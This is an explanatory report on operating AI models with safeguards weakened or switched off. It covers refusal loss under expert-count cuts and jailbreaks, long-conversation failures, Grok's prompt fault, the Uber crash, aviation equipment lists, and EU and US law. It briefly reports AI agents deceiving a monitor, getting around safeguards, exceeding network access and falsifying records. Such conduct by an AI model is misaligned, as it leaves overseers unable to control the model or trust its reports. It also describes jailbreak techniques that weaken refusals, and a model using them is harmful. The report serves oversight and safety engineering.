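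The added messages contained replies from the original chatbot, usually GPT-4o, and a model might copy the bad behaviour in them. Moore and colleagues adjusted for this and still found that length affected some behaviours. Each additional 100 messages raised delusional behaviour by about four percentage points and reduced discouragement of harm by about the same amount. They found no clear effect on flattery or active help with harm. They chose histories in which something had gone wrong, and their automated judge agreed with human labels only 77.9% of the time, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the exact rates.

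Other failures happen too early for a limit on session length to help. In *TAF-MED* (2026), a study of people who say they intend to treat themselves, models gave unsafe guidance in 26.4% of first replies, 63.0% of second replies and 53.1% of third replies. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) tested 18 chatbots in simulated conversations with teenagers. In chatbots without special instructions for young users, failures concerning diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points when the teenager pushed back on an answer.

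A longer conversation can also help a model recognise a problem. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent fifteen models the same 30 messages, one a day, from a fictional user gradually developing psychosis. Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised a possible clinical problem on day 3. GPT-5.1 Instant first did so on day 7 and consistently from day 21, but never advised the user to step away from the chatbot. Four models never recognised the problem. Claude Opus 3 and DeepSeek-V3 each mentioned professional help on day 3 and never again, much like the failure OpenAI had described. Each model had only one conversation, so the days might differ in another run.

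Ending long sessions could therefore help in some cases and do harm in others, because a fresh chat removes both the accumulated pressure and any evidence that the user is in danger. An operator that limits session length should carry the warning signs into the next chat, as OpenAI's safety summaries are meant to do.

### Cheaper serving

Many recent downloadable models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which a small network called the router sends each token to a few of many specialised parts, called experts. Qwen3-30B, for example, has 128 experts in each layer and normally uses eight per token. An operator can lower that number with a one-line change in common serving software. The model then often answers faster, because the computer reads less data from memory.

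Operators usually check such a change by testing accuracy. In *SafeStart* (November 2026), Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues also tested refusals. They gave nine models the same 472 harmful requests before and after reducing the number of experts. They presented each request plainly and inside two jailbreaks, one that told the model not to refuse and one that dictated the opening words of its answer. They used the classifier Llama Guard 3 to judge the answers and a second classifier as a check.

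The table shows the results for plain requests to Qwen3-30B, together with its score on a set of school maths problems.

| Experts per token | Harmful requests answered | Change according to the second classifier | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (normal) | 1.27% | – | 92.7% |
| 6 | 1.27% | −0.42 points | 92.0% |
| 4 | 2.54% | +1.48 points | 84.5% |
| 2 | 31.57% | +1.48 points | 3.1% |

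An operator who tested the model with six experts would see no change. With four, the model answered 12 requests instead of 6, a difference small enough to be chance. Under the jailbreak that discouraged refusals, milder cuts even made the model look safer, as it answered 10.0% of requests with eight experts, 5.7% with six and 3.2% with four. With two, it answered 34.8%, a jump the operator could not have predicted from the milder settings.

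But the 31.57% figure overstates the danger. The verdict changed from safe to harmful for 147 plain requests, but 67 of those answers were mostly repetition, and the second classifier found hardly any increase in harmful answers. With two experts, the model could solve almost no maths problems, so an accuracy test would have stopped the change before it reached users.

DeepSeek-MoE-16B is a better example of a sudden loss of refusals. With its normal six experts, it answered 37.5% of requests under the jailbreak that discouraged refusals. The share was about 37% with five or four experts, but rose to 51.3% with three. The second classifier found a similar increase, and only three of the 102 newly harmful answers were mostly repetition.

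Refusals can also weaken at a setting that looks reasonable. Potraghloo and colleagues cite a study of twelve models that recommends keeping about two thirds of the experts as a starting point. When they cut Qwen1.5-MoE from four experts to three, its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 58.2% to 57.6%, and the share of plain harmful requests it answered stayed at 7.6%. But with the jailbreak, the share it answered rose from 46.6% to 65.0%. Two people who labelled a sample of answers without knowing the setting found a smaller increase of about 14 percentage points.

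Of the seven models in the main comparison, a cut of this size made three significantly worse under that jailbreak and two safer, with no significant difference for the other two. A result for one model is therefore a poor guide to another. All the models were downloadable and fairly small, and the study doesn't show whether companies use such cuts in their hosted services.

Most of the damage occurs while the model reads the request and starts to answer. For Qwen1.5-MoE, 92 of the 101 answers that became harmful already differed from the original answer at the first token. Potraghloo and colleagues therefore built SafeStart, which uses the normal number of experts for the request and the first eight tokens of the answer, then switches to the smaller number. On the three affected models, SafeStart kept the increase in harmful answers to at most 1.3 percentage points and preserved at least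 85% of the speed gain in tests with small batches of requests.

SafeStart doesn't work against every attack. When a jailbreak dictated the opening words, the share of harmful requests that another model, Ling-lite, answered was 12.5 percentage points higher than in its original form with SafeStart, and 6.8 points higher with the plain cut. This is probably because the model now settled whether to help after the tokens that SafeStart protects. Potraghloo and colleagues tested only single exchanges, so they don't show whether the protection lasts through a long conversation.

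### Compression and further training

Operators can also make a model cheaper to run by storing its weights less precisely. This doesn't always weaken refusals. A compressed version of Qwen1.5-MoE lost more accuracy than the version with three experts, but under the same jailbreak, the share of harmful requests it answered was 8.5 percentage points lower than the original's. Potraghloo and colleagues cite research in which this kind of compression made little difference to the safety of most models.

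They also cite studies in which compressing the model's working memory of the conversation removed refusals with little loss of accuracy. This memory grows with every message, so operators have the strongest reason to compress it in long conversations, where safeguards may already be weaker. Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026) similarly warn in *SAFESHIELD* that compressing small models for phones and other local devices can create or worsen safety problems. A record that describes a model only as "compressed" leaves out the method, which may determine whether the model still refuses.

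The evidence on harmless further training is also mixed. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) found that training on ordinary, harmless data could weaken the refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, though less than training on harmful examples did. In research on helpful-only models, some harmless datasets made OpenAI's GPT-4o more misaligned, but harmless training didn't cause the problems that the MATS and Anthropic fellows traced to training against refusals. A company that trains a model on its own customer-service records may weaken the model's safeguards, and can find out only by testing the finished version.

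### The instructions that changed Grok

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages and praise of Hitler on the social network X. In a statement on X on 12 July, xAI apologised and said that an update to software that gives Grok its instructions had brought back outdated code, which made the chatbot susceptible to users' posts, including extremist ones. xAI said the fault was independent of the underlying language model and the update had been active for 16 hours.

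xAI noticed the responses on the morning of 8 July and ran experiments to find the instructions responsible. They told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to keep its reply engaging. A reviewer might have accepted each of these instructions separately. Combined, they led Grok to match the tone of whatever it was replying to, and some of those posts were extremist.

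xAI said it had removed the outdated code and restructured the system, and it promised to publish the new system prompt. Outsiders can check a published prompt for bad instructions, but neither that check nor safety tests that use the intended prompt would expose this fault if the software sent the model different text. Operators need to test and log the complete text that reaches the model, including everything the software adds.

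Safeguards can also weaken while every component is still running, if a fault occurs between components. Zhou and colleagues' SafeShield system checks requests, retrieves documents, and verifies the answer against them. When the researchers stopped passing the retrieved documents to the final check but left every component running, the share of correct decisions about releasing an answer fell from 96.0% to 69.5%. A status page that shows only whether each component is running would not have shown the problem.

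### Testing and restoring a configuration

Potraghloo and colleagues recommend testing refusals for each model and each cost-saving method before switching it on, with the exact number of experts that users will get. The other cases support extending this rule to every new model, prompt and fine-tuned version, though this is an inference. Running the team's set of 1,416 requests takes minutes on one graphics processor. The tests would also need to include jailbreaks, since plain requests did not reveal the change in Qwen1.5-MoE.

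Such a test needs a baseline for normal variation. When Potraghloo and colleagues reran unchanged models with the requests in a different order, the verdict changed for up to 12.5% of requests, although the overall rate moved by at most 2.75 percentage points. An operator who knows this range is less likely to stop a good update because of noise or dismiss a real decline as noise.

Salmani and Lewis recommend measuring safety at different conversation lengths, the time until the first unsafe answer, and whether the model recovers after it has partly complied. They also suggest safeguards that detect repeated attempts at the same harmful goal across a whole conversation. None of these researchers proposes a fixed maximum length, and OpenAI's product only suggests a break. The case for a limit is therefore inferred from the evidence, which doesn't support one number for all systems. An operator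 could set the limit at the longest conversation it has tested, and test longer ones when users need them.

Zhou and colleagues propose logging every safety decision, including decisions to let a request through, with the rule that applied, the evidence consulted and the outcome. This log helps explain a single bad answer. The operator also needs a record of the tested configuration to connect that answer with a test result, though this is again an inference. The record should identify the exact model version, any compression or further training, the number of active experts, the serving software, the full prompt and the longest conversation tested. These values should come from the running system. Potraghloo and colleagues did this for the number of experts, checking the loaded setting in every run instead of relying on the requested one.

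OpenAI concluded from its long-running model that developers should combine tests before deployment with limited, monitored use and the ability to pause or roll back to an earlier version. Saving only the old weights would not have been enough in Grok's case, because the fault was in the instructions. Along with the weights, the saved version has to include the prompt, serving settings and filters that the operator tested together. Staff can then restore it as soon as they see harmful answers and look for the fault afterwards.

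## Road and air precedents for operating with a protection switched off

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own experimental driving system. Volvo's automatic emergency braking was off whenever that system was in control, and Uber relied on the person in the driver's seat instead.

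The detailed record comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates accidents. The NTSB had the car's data, its video and the operator's phone records.

### The last six seconds

The car's sensors detected the woman in good time, but the software never recognised her as a pedestrian.

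| Seconds before impact | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Radar detects the woman, and the software classes her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | The software switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | It classes her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | It classes her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her |
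| 1.2 | 43 mph | It classes her as a bicycle in the car's path and can no longer steer around her; a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | The delay ends, an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | The operator takes the wheel |

Uber had not designed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily towards the car's lane.

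Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when it began. The car travelled about 19 metres during the delay. Uber had also programmed the software to brake hard only if this would avoid a collision completely. When the delay ended, the software calculated that it could not avoid a collision, so it did not brake hard to soften the impact.

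The NTSB accepts that a short delay can be reasonable in an experimental system that often raises false alarms. It objects to combining this delay with a rule against braking to soften a crash, which left even more to the operator.

### Volvo's emergency brake

Volvo sells the XC90 with a system that warns the driver of a collision and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. Volvo and Uber considered this system incompatible with Uber's because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake unit had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Uber had a real technical reason to switch Volvo's system off, but it did not replace all the protection it removed.

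Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car with Volvo's system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the car was travelling at about 43 mph, the top speed for which Volvo had designed the pedestrian detection. However, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, repeated the crash on a closed track with a dummy, and the standard car either avoided it or slowed down considerably. The NTSB concludes that Volvo's system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

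By December 2018 Uber had moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo which system's braking command would take priority. The incompatibility between the two companies' systems had taken at most nine months to solve. An AI developer who says that a safeguard cannot run during a test should therefore have to show that nobody can adapt the safeguard or the test to make them compatible.

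### One operator instead of two

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to note unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person with a simpler tablet. This allowed Uber to run more cars. Other companies, such as Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019). The NTSB points out that a second person can notice a hazard and remind the driver to pay attention.

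Uber now relied on a single operator to compensate for the disabled automatic braking, the delay and the software's poor handling of pedestrians. On the night of the crash, the operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds straight. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start to react.

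The NTSB names the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It lists Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing causes.

### Automation complacency

Automation complacency means that people monitor an automated system less carefully than they should, typically because it rarely fails. The NTSB cites evidence of it from simulated industrial plants, air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. It had also found that drivers relied too much on partial automation in two earlier car crashes, in Florida and California. In the research it cites, people were worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom failed, so people can become less attentive as a system becomes more reliable. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and the operator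 had completed it 73 times in self-driving mode.

Watching a show at the wheel looks more like misconduct than inattention. The NTSB calls it deliberate but also describes such long distraction as a typical effect of complacency. Both explanations can be true, since the operator would presumably have been less willing to watch if she had expected to need the brake. Uber could dismiss an employee for misconduct, but it had to expect her replacement to become complacent too.

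The NTSB found that neither the operator's experience nor her knowledge of the system was a factor in the crash, so lack of training does not explain it. Uber's training programme lasted at least three weeks and included a closed course where motorised dummies simulated pedestrians, including jaywalkers. Trainees had to pass a written test and a driving test, then work alongside a mentor.

Supervision was much weaker. Every car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually did so only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 operators who had broken the ban on phones. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked this operator's recordings before the crash. Uber had rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

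People who supervise AI agents have a similar task. At the rate Anthropic reported for Mythos 5.1 getting around its safeguards in internal use, a person reading a random sample would see at least 10,000 harmless completions for each bad one, and people miss failures in this kind of work. An automated monitor doesn't get bored, so it makes sense to have one read everything first. But it can fail in other ways. For example, Anthropic's monitor accepted Mythos 5's claim that its targets were simulated. People also have to act on what the monitor finds, and in June 2026 OpenAI's staff let a run continue after an alert.

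Developers that offer models with reduced safeguards to vetted customers could require training in how to contain an agent. But the Tempe operator had been thoroughly trained, so developers should also check what people do after the training.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped its road tests the day after the crash. It resumed them on 20 December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, with a top speed of 25 mph, down from 45. It now kept Volvo's warning and braking system on. Uber had also gradually shortened and then removed the delay before hard braking, and the car would brake hard even when this could only soften an impact. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it had tested this only at the lower speed.

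Uber again put two people in each test car. A new camera system sounded a chime when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber limited time in that seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two. It also set up a separate safety department and let any employee request a suspension of testing.

In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Uber ran this simulation itself and knew what had gone wrong, so the result is weak evidence about other accidents. The camera is probably the more useful change for operators of other systems, because it checks whether the person compensating for the disabled protection is paying attention.

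### Design conditions, fallback and the safe stop

An automated vehicle's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is designed to run. In Tempe, Uber's domain covered mapped city and country roads, speeds up to 45 mph, and any weather except heavy rain or snow. The software would not start outside a mapped route, but operators had to judge the weather themselves.

The University of York's *Defining the operating environment* explains that a developer must show the vehicle drives safely under its defined operating conditions and detects when they no longer hold. The vehicle must then hand control to a person or reach a safe state. Anthropic's cyber tests had no such detection, so for months nobody noticed that the supposedly closed network was open.

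In automated driving, the fallback is the response to a serious failure or to leaving the design conditions. FAME's *Dynamic driving task fallback* (2024), a European glossary entry, notes that a system able to drive isn't necessarily able to perform the fallback. At Level 3 of the industry's scale from 0 to 5, the system does all the driving under its design conditions, but a person may have to take over. Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, a law firm's guide, says this person must respond in time to a request from the system and to a vehicle failure. The person must also decide whether and how to bring the car to a minimal risk condition.

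A minimal risk condition is roughly a safe stop. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) gives the industry definition, a condition that reduces the risk of a crash when the vehicle cannot or should not complete its trip. The British standards body BSI has a stricter definition in *Minimal risk condition* (March 2022), which requires the vehicle to be stable and stopped. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) calls the term ambiguous. This matters in practice because a stopped car can still be unsafe, for example in a fast lane.

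Uber had a reasonable fallback for when the car reached the end of the mapped route. The car alerted the operator beforehand, alerted her again when its system disengaged, and slowed down if she did not respond. If a person was in the road, the car gave no alert until the delay had ended, so the operator could expect less warning of a collision than of the end of the map.

An AI agent, like a car in a fast lane, can stop in the wrong place. If it stops while moving a company's records from one database to another, it might leave both incomplete. Its operator has to decide in advance where it can stop, who will finish or reverse its work, and which credentials to withdraw. Stopping one agent may not be enough if others can keep using the access it obtained.

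### Aviation's list of what may be broken

Airlines routinely fly with some equipment out of order, but only with written permission, which they get from a document called the minimum equipment list (MEL). The use of these lists had become institutionalised by the mid-1960s, according to AviationPros' *Minimum Equipment Lists*. *Development and Use of an Operator's MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes the current system.

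The FAA approves a master list for each type of aircraft, showing which equipment may be inoperative at take-off. An airline uses it to write its own list, which may be stricter but not looser, and the FAA approves that too. Any equipment that affects airworthiness and isn't on the list must work before take-off. The list leaves out wings and engines because no aircraft may fly without them.

For each item, the list gives the number that must work, the conditions for flying without the others and the time allowed for repair. (M) means that someone, normally a mechanic, must first carry out a maintenance procedure. (O) means that the crew or other qualified staff must follow a special operating procedure. Category B items need repair within three days, category C within ten and category D within 120, not counting the day someone records the fault. Category A items have their own limits, which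 can be in flights or hours instead of days.

According to SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference site, European rules allow an aircraft to fly for up to ten days without a working TCAS II, a system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft and tells them how to avoid a collision. Local limits can be shorter, such as three days in Germany.

An airline that wants to add an item to the master list must explain what the item does, what takes over its function when it fails, and what the next most critical failure would be. It must also describe the extra work for the crew and the effect in an emergency. If Uber had answered these questions about Volvo's brake, it would have had to name the operator as the replacement and an inattentive operator as the next most critical failure, which would have made it hard to justify removing the second person.

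### One entry, from fault to repair

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *ED Decision 2014/004/R* (2014) contains a model entry for an autopilot on flights other than commercial air transport. The entry puts the autopilot in category C and does not require any autopilot to work at departure. It is marked (M) and (O), and one of its conditions is that the faulty autopilot has been deactivated.

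Suppose an American operator had the same entry on its approved list, and a pilot recorded an autopilot fault at 10 a.m. on 26 January. A mechanic would deactivate the autopilot, and the crew would follow a procedure for flying without it. A cockpit notice would mark the autopilot as out of service. Veryon's *Mastering MELs Webinar Series Resources and Q and A* quotes the FAA's rule that the notice should be next to the item's control where practical. If the operator used a dispatch release, the document that authorises a flight, the release should list the fault and any limits on the flight. The captain could still insist on a repair before departure, according to AviationPros.

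The ten days would begin on 27 January and end at midnight on 5 February. The operator could extend this period once, by up to ten more days, but should notify the FAA within 24 hours of the extension. The FAA can withdraw this right from operators that abuse it. The operator's supervisors should review the reason for the delay and the expected repair date. They should also review the number of open faults on the aircraft, because one broken part can make another more important.

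The minimum equipment list applies only until take-off. If the autopilot fails while the aircraft is taxiing, the crew must have the fault repaired or formally deferred before departure. If it fails in the air, they follow the flight manual and apply the list before the next flight.

### Where the comparison fails

OpenAI's safety cases deal with whether a training run may begin. A minimum equipment list would add rules for operating when some of the protections those cases rely on are missing.

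The aviation precedent is hard to apply to a model's safety training, mainly because engineers know what an aircraft part does and can measure how often it fails. Safety training has no single function, and its effect and failure rate vary with the request, the serving settings and the model version, so nobody can calculate how many days a model may safely run without it. A classifier is more like an aircraft part because it is separate and has a narrower task, but it faces attackers who learn to evade it, which an autopilot in ordinary service does not.

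Calendar days are also a poor measure for agents, because thousands of them can do a lot in one day. OpenAI's agents reached the internet the day after the July restart, within the three days that aviation allows for a category B repair. An AI operator could follow the idea behind category A and set limits in runs or total hours of agent work.

A minimum equipment list assumes that someone will repair the inoperative item. But a vetted customer may use a model with relaxed safeguards indefinitely, and a company may keep a helpful-only model for years. For a lasting major change to an aircraft, the FAA can issue a supplemental type certificate, which approves both the change and its effect on the original design. Developers could similarly assess a model with permanently relaxed safeguards as a new version rather than as the old model with a part missing.

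The time limit for a repair starts only when someone discovers the fault. Anthropic's contractor chats ran without biological-weapons classifiers for eleven months, and a time limit would have helped only if someone had recorded the setting as a missing safeguard. Then even aviation's longest standard limit, 120 days, would have forced a review after about four months.

### What still applies to language models

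Operators can set time limits, name a responsible person and add compensating measures without knowing the failure rate. A shorter test leaves less time for something to go wrong, whether the model leaves its scope in one run out of ten or one out of a thousand. Choosing the time limit still takes judgement, so an operator should start with a short one and extend it only after someone has read the logs.

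Naming the person responsible is even simpler. The FAA expects an airline to list, by job title, the duties of the people who manage its programme, and to have a procedure for approving extensions. A similar rule for AI systems would require a specific person to approve each extra day without classifiers and explain why the work was not finished.

A closed network can protect outsiders however badly the model behaves, as long as it stays closed. Operators have to verify such a compensating measure before the run and keep checking it, because neither the Tempe operator nor Anthropic's supposedly closed network provided protection when it was needed.

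The rule that everything not on the list must work may be even more useful. Under it, somebody at OpenAI would have had to ask permission and say what would replace the production prompt and the reviewer model before leaving them out in July 2026.

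## What laws and standards require to be documented

For some AI systems, the European Union's AI Act requires documents that would show what a safeguard was for, who was supervising the system and how to stop it. The Act has no equivalent of aviation's minimum equipment lists, so it does not specify which safeguards a system may run without, or for how long.

The EU changed many of these rules in 2026. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records the Parliament's vote on 16 June. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the changes took effect on 27 July and were the first formal amendments to the AI Act since its adoption in 2024. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke,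 contains the full wording.

### Which systems the strict rules cover, and from when

Most of the EU AI Act's documentation duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and emergency patient triage. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on medical devices and lifts. An AI system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment before sale.

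The duties for Annex III systems now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. For Annex I systems they start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Existing systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

These rules would not have covered most of the cases from July 2026. Attacking software in a test is not a listed high-risk use, and the Act exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market. Someone who runs a downloaded model for personal purposes also has no duties as a user. The high-risk rules mainly affect businesses and public bodies that build a model into a service and then adjust its filters.

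### What the provider must write down

The Act distinguishes between a provider, which develops a system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name, and a deployer, which uses the system in its work. A software company that sells a triage assistant is a provider, and the hospital that buys it is a deployer.

Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions for use. These must state the system's purpose, how accurate and robust it was in testing, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce its accuracy or robustness. They must also describe circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. They must set out the human oversight measures and, where relevant, explain how to collect and read the logs.

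The article does not mention filters, but if customers can switch one off, the provider can foresee that some will. The instructions should therefore explain what happens when it is off. The provider would have no basis for explaining this without testing the system with the filter off.

Article 14 requires a design that lets people supervise the system effectively. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, override its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it "to a halt in a safe state". The safe state matters for agents, which can do damage by stopping in the wrong place. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, which is closely related to the complacency investigators found in Uber's test driver.

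Article 15 requires a provider to make its system as resilient as possible to errors and faults. The provider may use backup or fail-safe plans to do this, but the article does not require a particular fallback or specify whether the system should fail open or closed. Still, a provider that built a high-risk service on Azure and never checked for the marker of a failed filter would find it hard to argue that its system was as resilient as possible.

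The same article requires the system to perform consistently in accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. This could apply to safeguards that weaken in long conversations or after someone makes the model cheaper to run, but a model's failure to refuse a request it used to refuse doesn't fit neatly under any of the three.

Article 12, on automatic logs, may be the most useful provision for reduced-safeguard operation. The system must be able to record events that help identify when it may become dangerous or undergo a "substantial modification", which has large legal consequences. If switching off a filter could have either effect, the system should log the change. On Anthropic's contractor platforms, by contrast, switching off the filters also stopped the logging of flagged traffic.

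Providers must also keep technical documentation up to date and available to the authorities for ten years. It must include software versions, changes to the system over its life, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. If a test turns out to have been misconfigured, the signature identifies someone who can explain the configuration.

### What the deployer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to use a system according to its instructions and to assign its supervision to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority is useful in addition to training because a supervisor who can only give advice may be unable to stop the system.

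The deployer must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. As worded, the duty to suspend covers only use that follows the instructions. A deployer that ignored them might argue that the duty doesn't apply, but it would already be breaking the rule to follow them.

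Both the provider and the deployer must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law, such as a data protection law, provides otherwise. Some AI companies keep records of internal use or customer traffic for only 30 days. Because the duty covers only logs under a company's control, a developer that stores no logs for a customer does not have to keep any for that customer.

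Article 4, on AI literacy, already applies and covers every AI system used at work, whatever its risk level. Until July 2026, providers and deployers had to do their best to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Now they must take measures to support the development of staff's AI literacy, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

The change weakens the general duty. A company could perhaps comply by offering a course that few employees finished. Article 26 still requires the people who supervise high-risk systems to be trained. Of these two duties, only the general one applies to other systems, including a programming agent with its filters relaxed. Article 4 is not on the Act's list of duties that carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, although EU countries can set other penalties.

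### Does switching off a safeguard turn the user into the provider?

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a deployer that makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system becomes its provider in place of the original company. The deployer then takes over the documentation, the risk management and the conformity assessment (the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements).

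The Act defines a substantial modification as a change made after the system is on the market or in use that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter its intended purpose.

There is a good case that switching off a filter can meet this definition. If the provider relied on the filter to show that its system was robust and its risks acceptable, the provider's assessment no longer describes the system once the filter is off. The definition requires only that the change affect compliance, so an authority might not have to prove that the system had become unlawful. A practical reason to read the definition this way is that otherwise the deployer would not become the provider, and nobody would be responsible for testing the changed system.

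The case against treating a deployer that disables a safeguard as a provider is strongest when the original provider supplied the setting for doing so. A provider that offers such a setting, tests the system with the safeguard on and off, and covers both in its assessment has plainly foreseen the change. Changing a setting also seems minor compared with retraining a model, and a provider's duties would be heavy for a hospital or school with no developers of its own. The Act can already punish a deployer that ignores the instructions, without making it a provider.

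For most Annex III uses, including triage, the provider carries out the conformity assessment without an outside body. A capable deployer could do this, but it would need detailed information about the system. The amended Article 25 requires the original provider to share technical documentation and known limitations and failure modes, and to give access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, but that exception is of little use to a company whose system was high-risk from the start.

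Whether switching off a filter is a substantial modification should therefore depend mainly on what the provider assessed. It probably is not one if the conformity assessment covers operation without the filter, but probably is if the assessment assumes that the filter is on, at least when the filter helps meet a legal requirement. A filter that only blocks swear words in a credit-scoring tool would not help meet one. A menu setting that switches the filter off should not be enough to show that the provider assessed this, because a provider may offer a setting without testing it.

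Temporary changes are harder to classify. The definition has no minimum duration, so an hour without a filter could in principle count, but an authority would probably treat an hour of supervised troubleshooting differently from a permanent change. If a filter fails by itself, it is difficult to say that the deployer has made a modification. That argument is less convincing once the deployer knows about the fault and decides to keep running the system.

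A deployer can also become a provider without changing any safeguard. If a hospital takes a general-purpose chatbot that was not sold as a high-risk system and starts using it to rank emergency patients, it has changed the chatbot's intended purpose. Under Article 25, this alone makes the hospital the provider.

### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The rules for high-risk systems depend on how a system is used, but developers of general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra have separate duties that apply however their customers use the model. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

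For models that pose a "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, the developer's technical documentation must describe how it evaluated the model, any adversarial testing, and any adaptation, including alignment and fine-tuning. A separate annex lists the minimum information for companies that build on a general-purpose model. The list includes the permitted uses, software versions and licence, but has no separate entry for safeguards. A developer could apparently supply every item without explaining which filters run by default.

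The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter, which covers models with systemic risk, calls for safeguards that withstand adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaks. Its examples include filters, refusal training and gradual release.

Before putting such a model on the market, the developer sends the EU's AI Office a model report. The report has to describe the safeguards, explain why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable, and state the conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. For example, if the reasoning depends on a classifier, a developer that offers customers a version without the classifier should have to explain why the risk is still acceptable.

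Under the Code, developers should also give independent outside evaluators access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model if one exists. Because this lets people outside the company use a riskier version, the access needs containment rules such as those Anthropic now sets for its test partners.

The Code's deadlines for a first report on a serious incident depend on the harm:

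| Harm | Deadline after the developer learns of the model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The Hugging Face breach would probably belong in the second row. OpenAI disclosed the breach a day after linking it to its own agents, so the company would have had little trouble meeting the deadline. But the deadline starts only when the developer learns of an incident, so, like OpenAI's own 30-minute rule, it doesn't help the developer notice one.

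The Act also leaves a gap for models that a company never intends to sell, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. The internal research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack might therefore fall outside the definition, while GPT-5.6 Sol would not.

### California, New York and Illinois

US state laws cover internal use more extensively. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover risks from the developer's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three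 months. These summaries are mandatory, unlike the voluntary reports on internal use that researchers have proposed.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law defines these incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was injured in the July breaches. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring can count without any injury, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happened outside a test designed to provoke it.

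OpenAI's agents falsified some of their records during a test of cyber skills, not of deception. This arguably meets the law's definition, but one could also argue that small, obvious falsifications do not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A law meant to give early warning should be clear about a case this serious.

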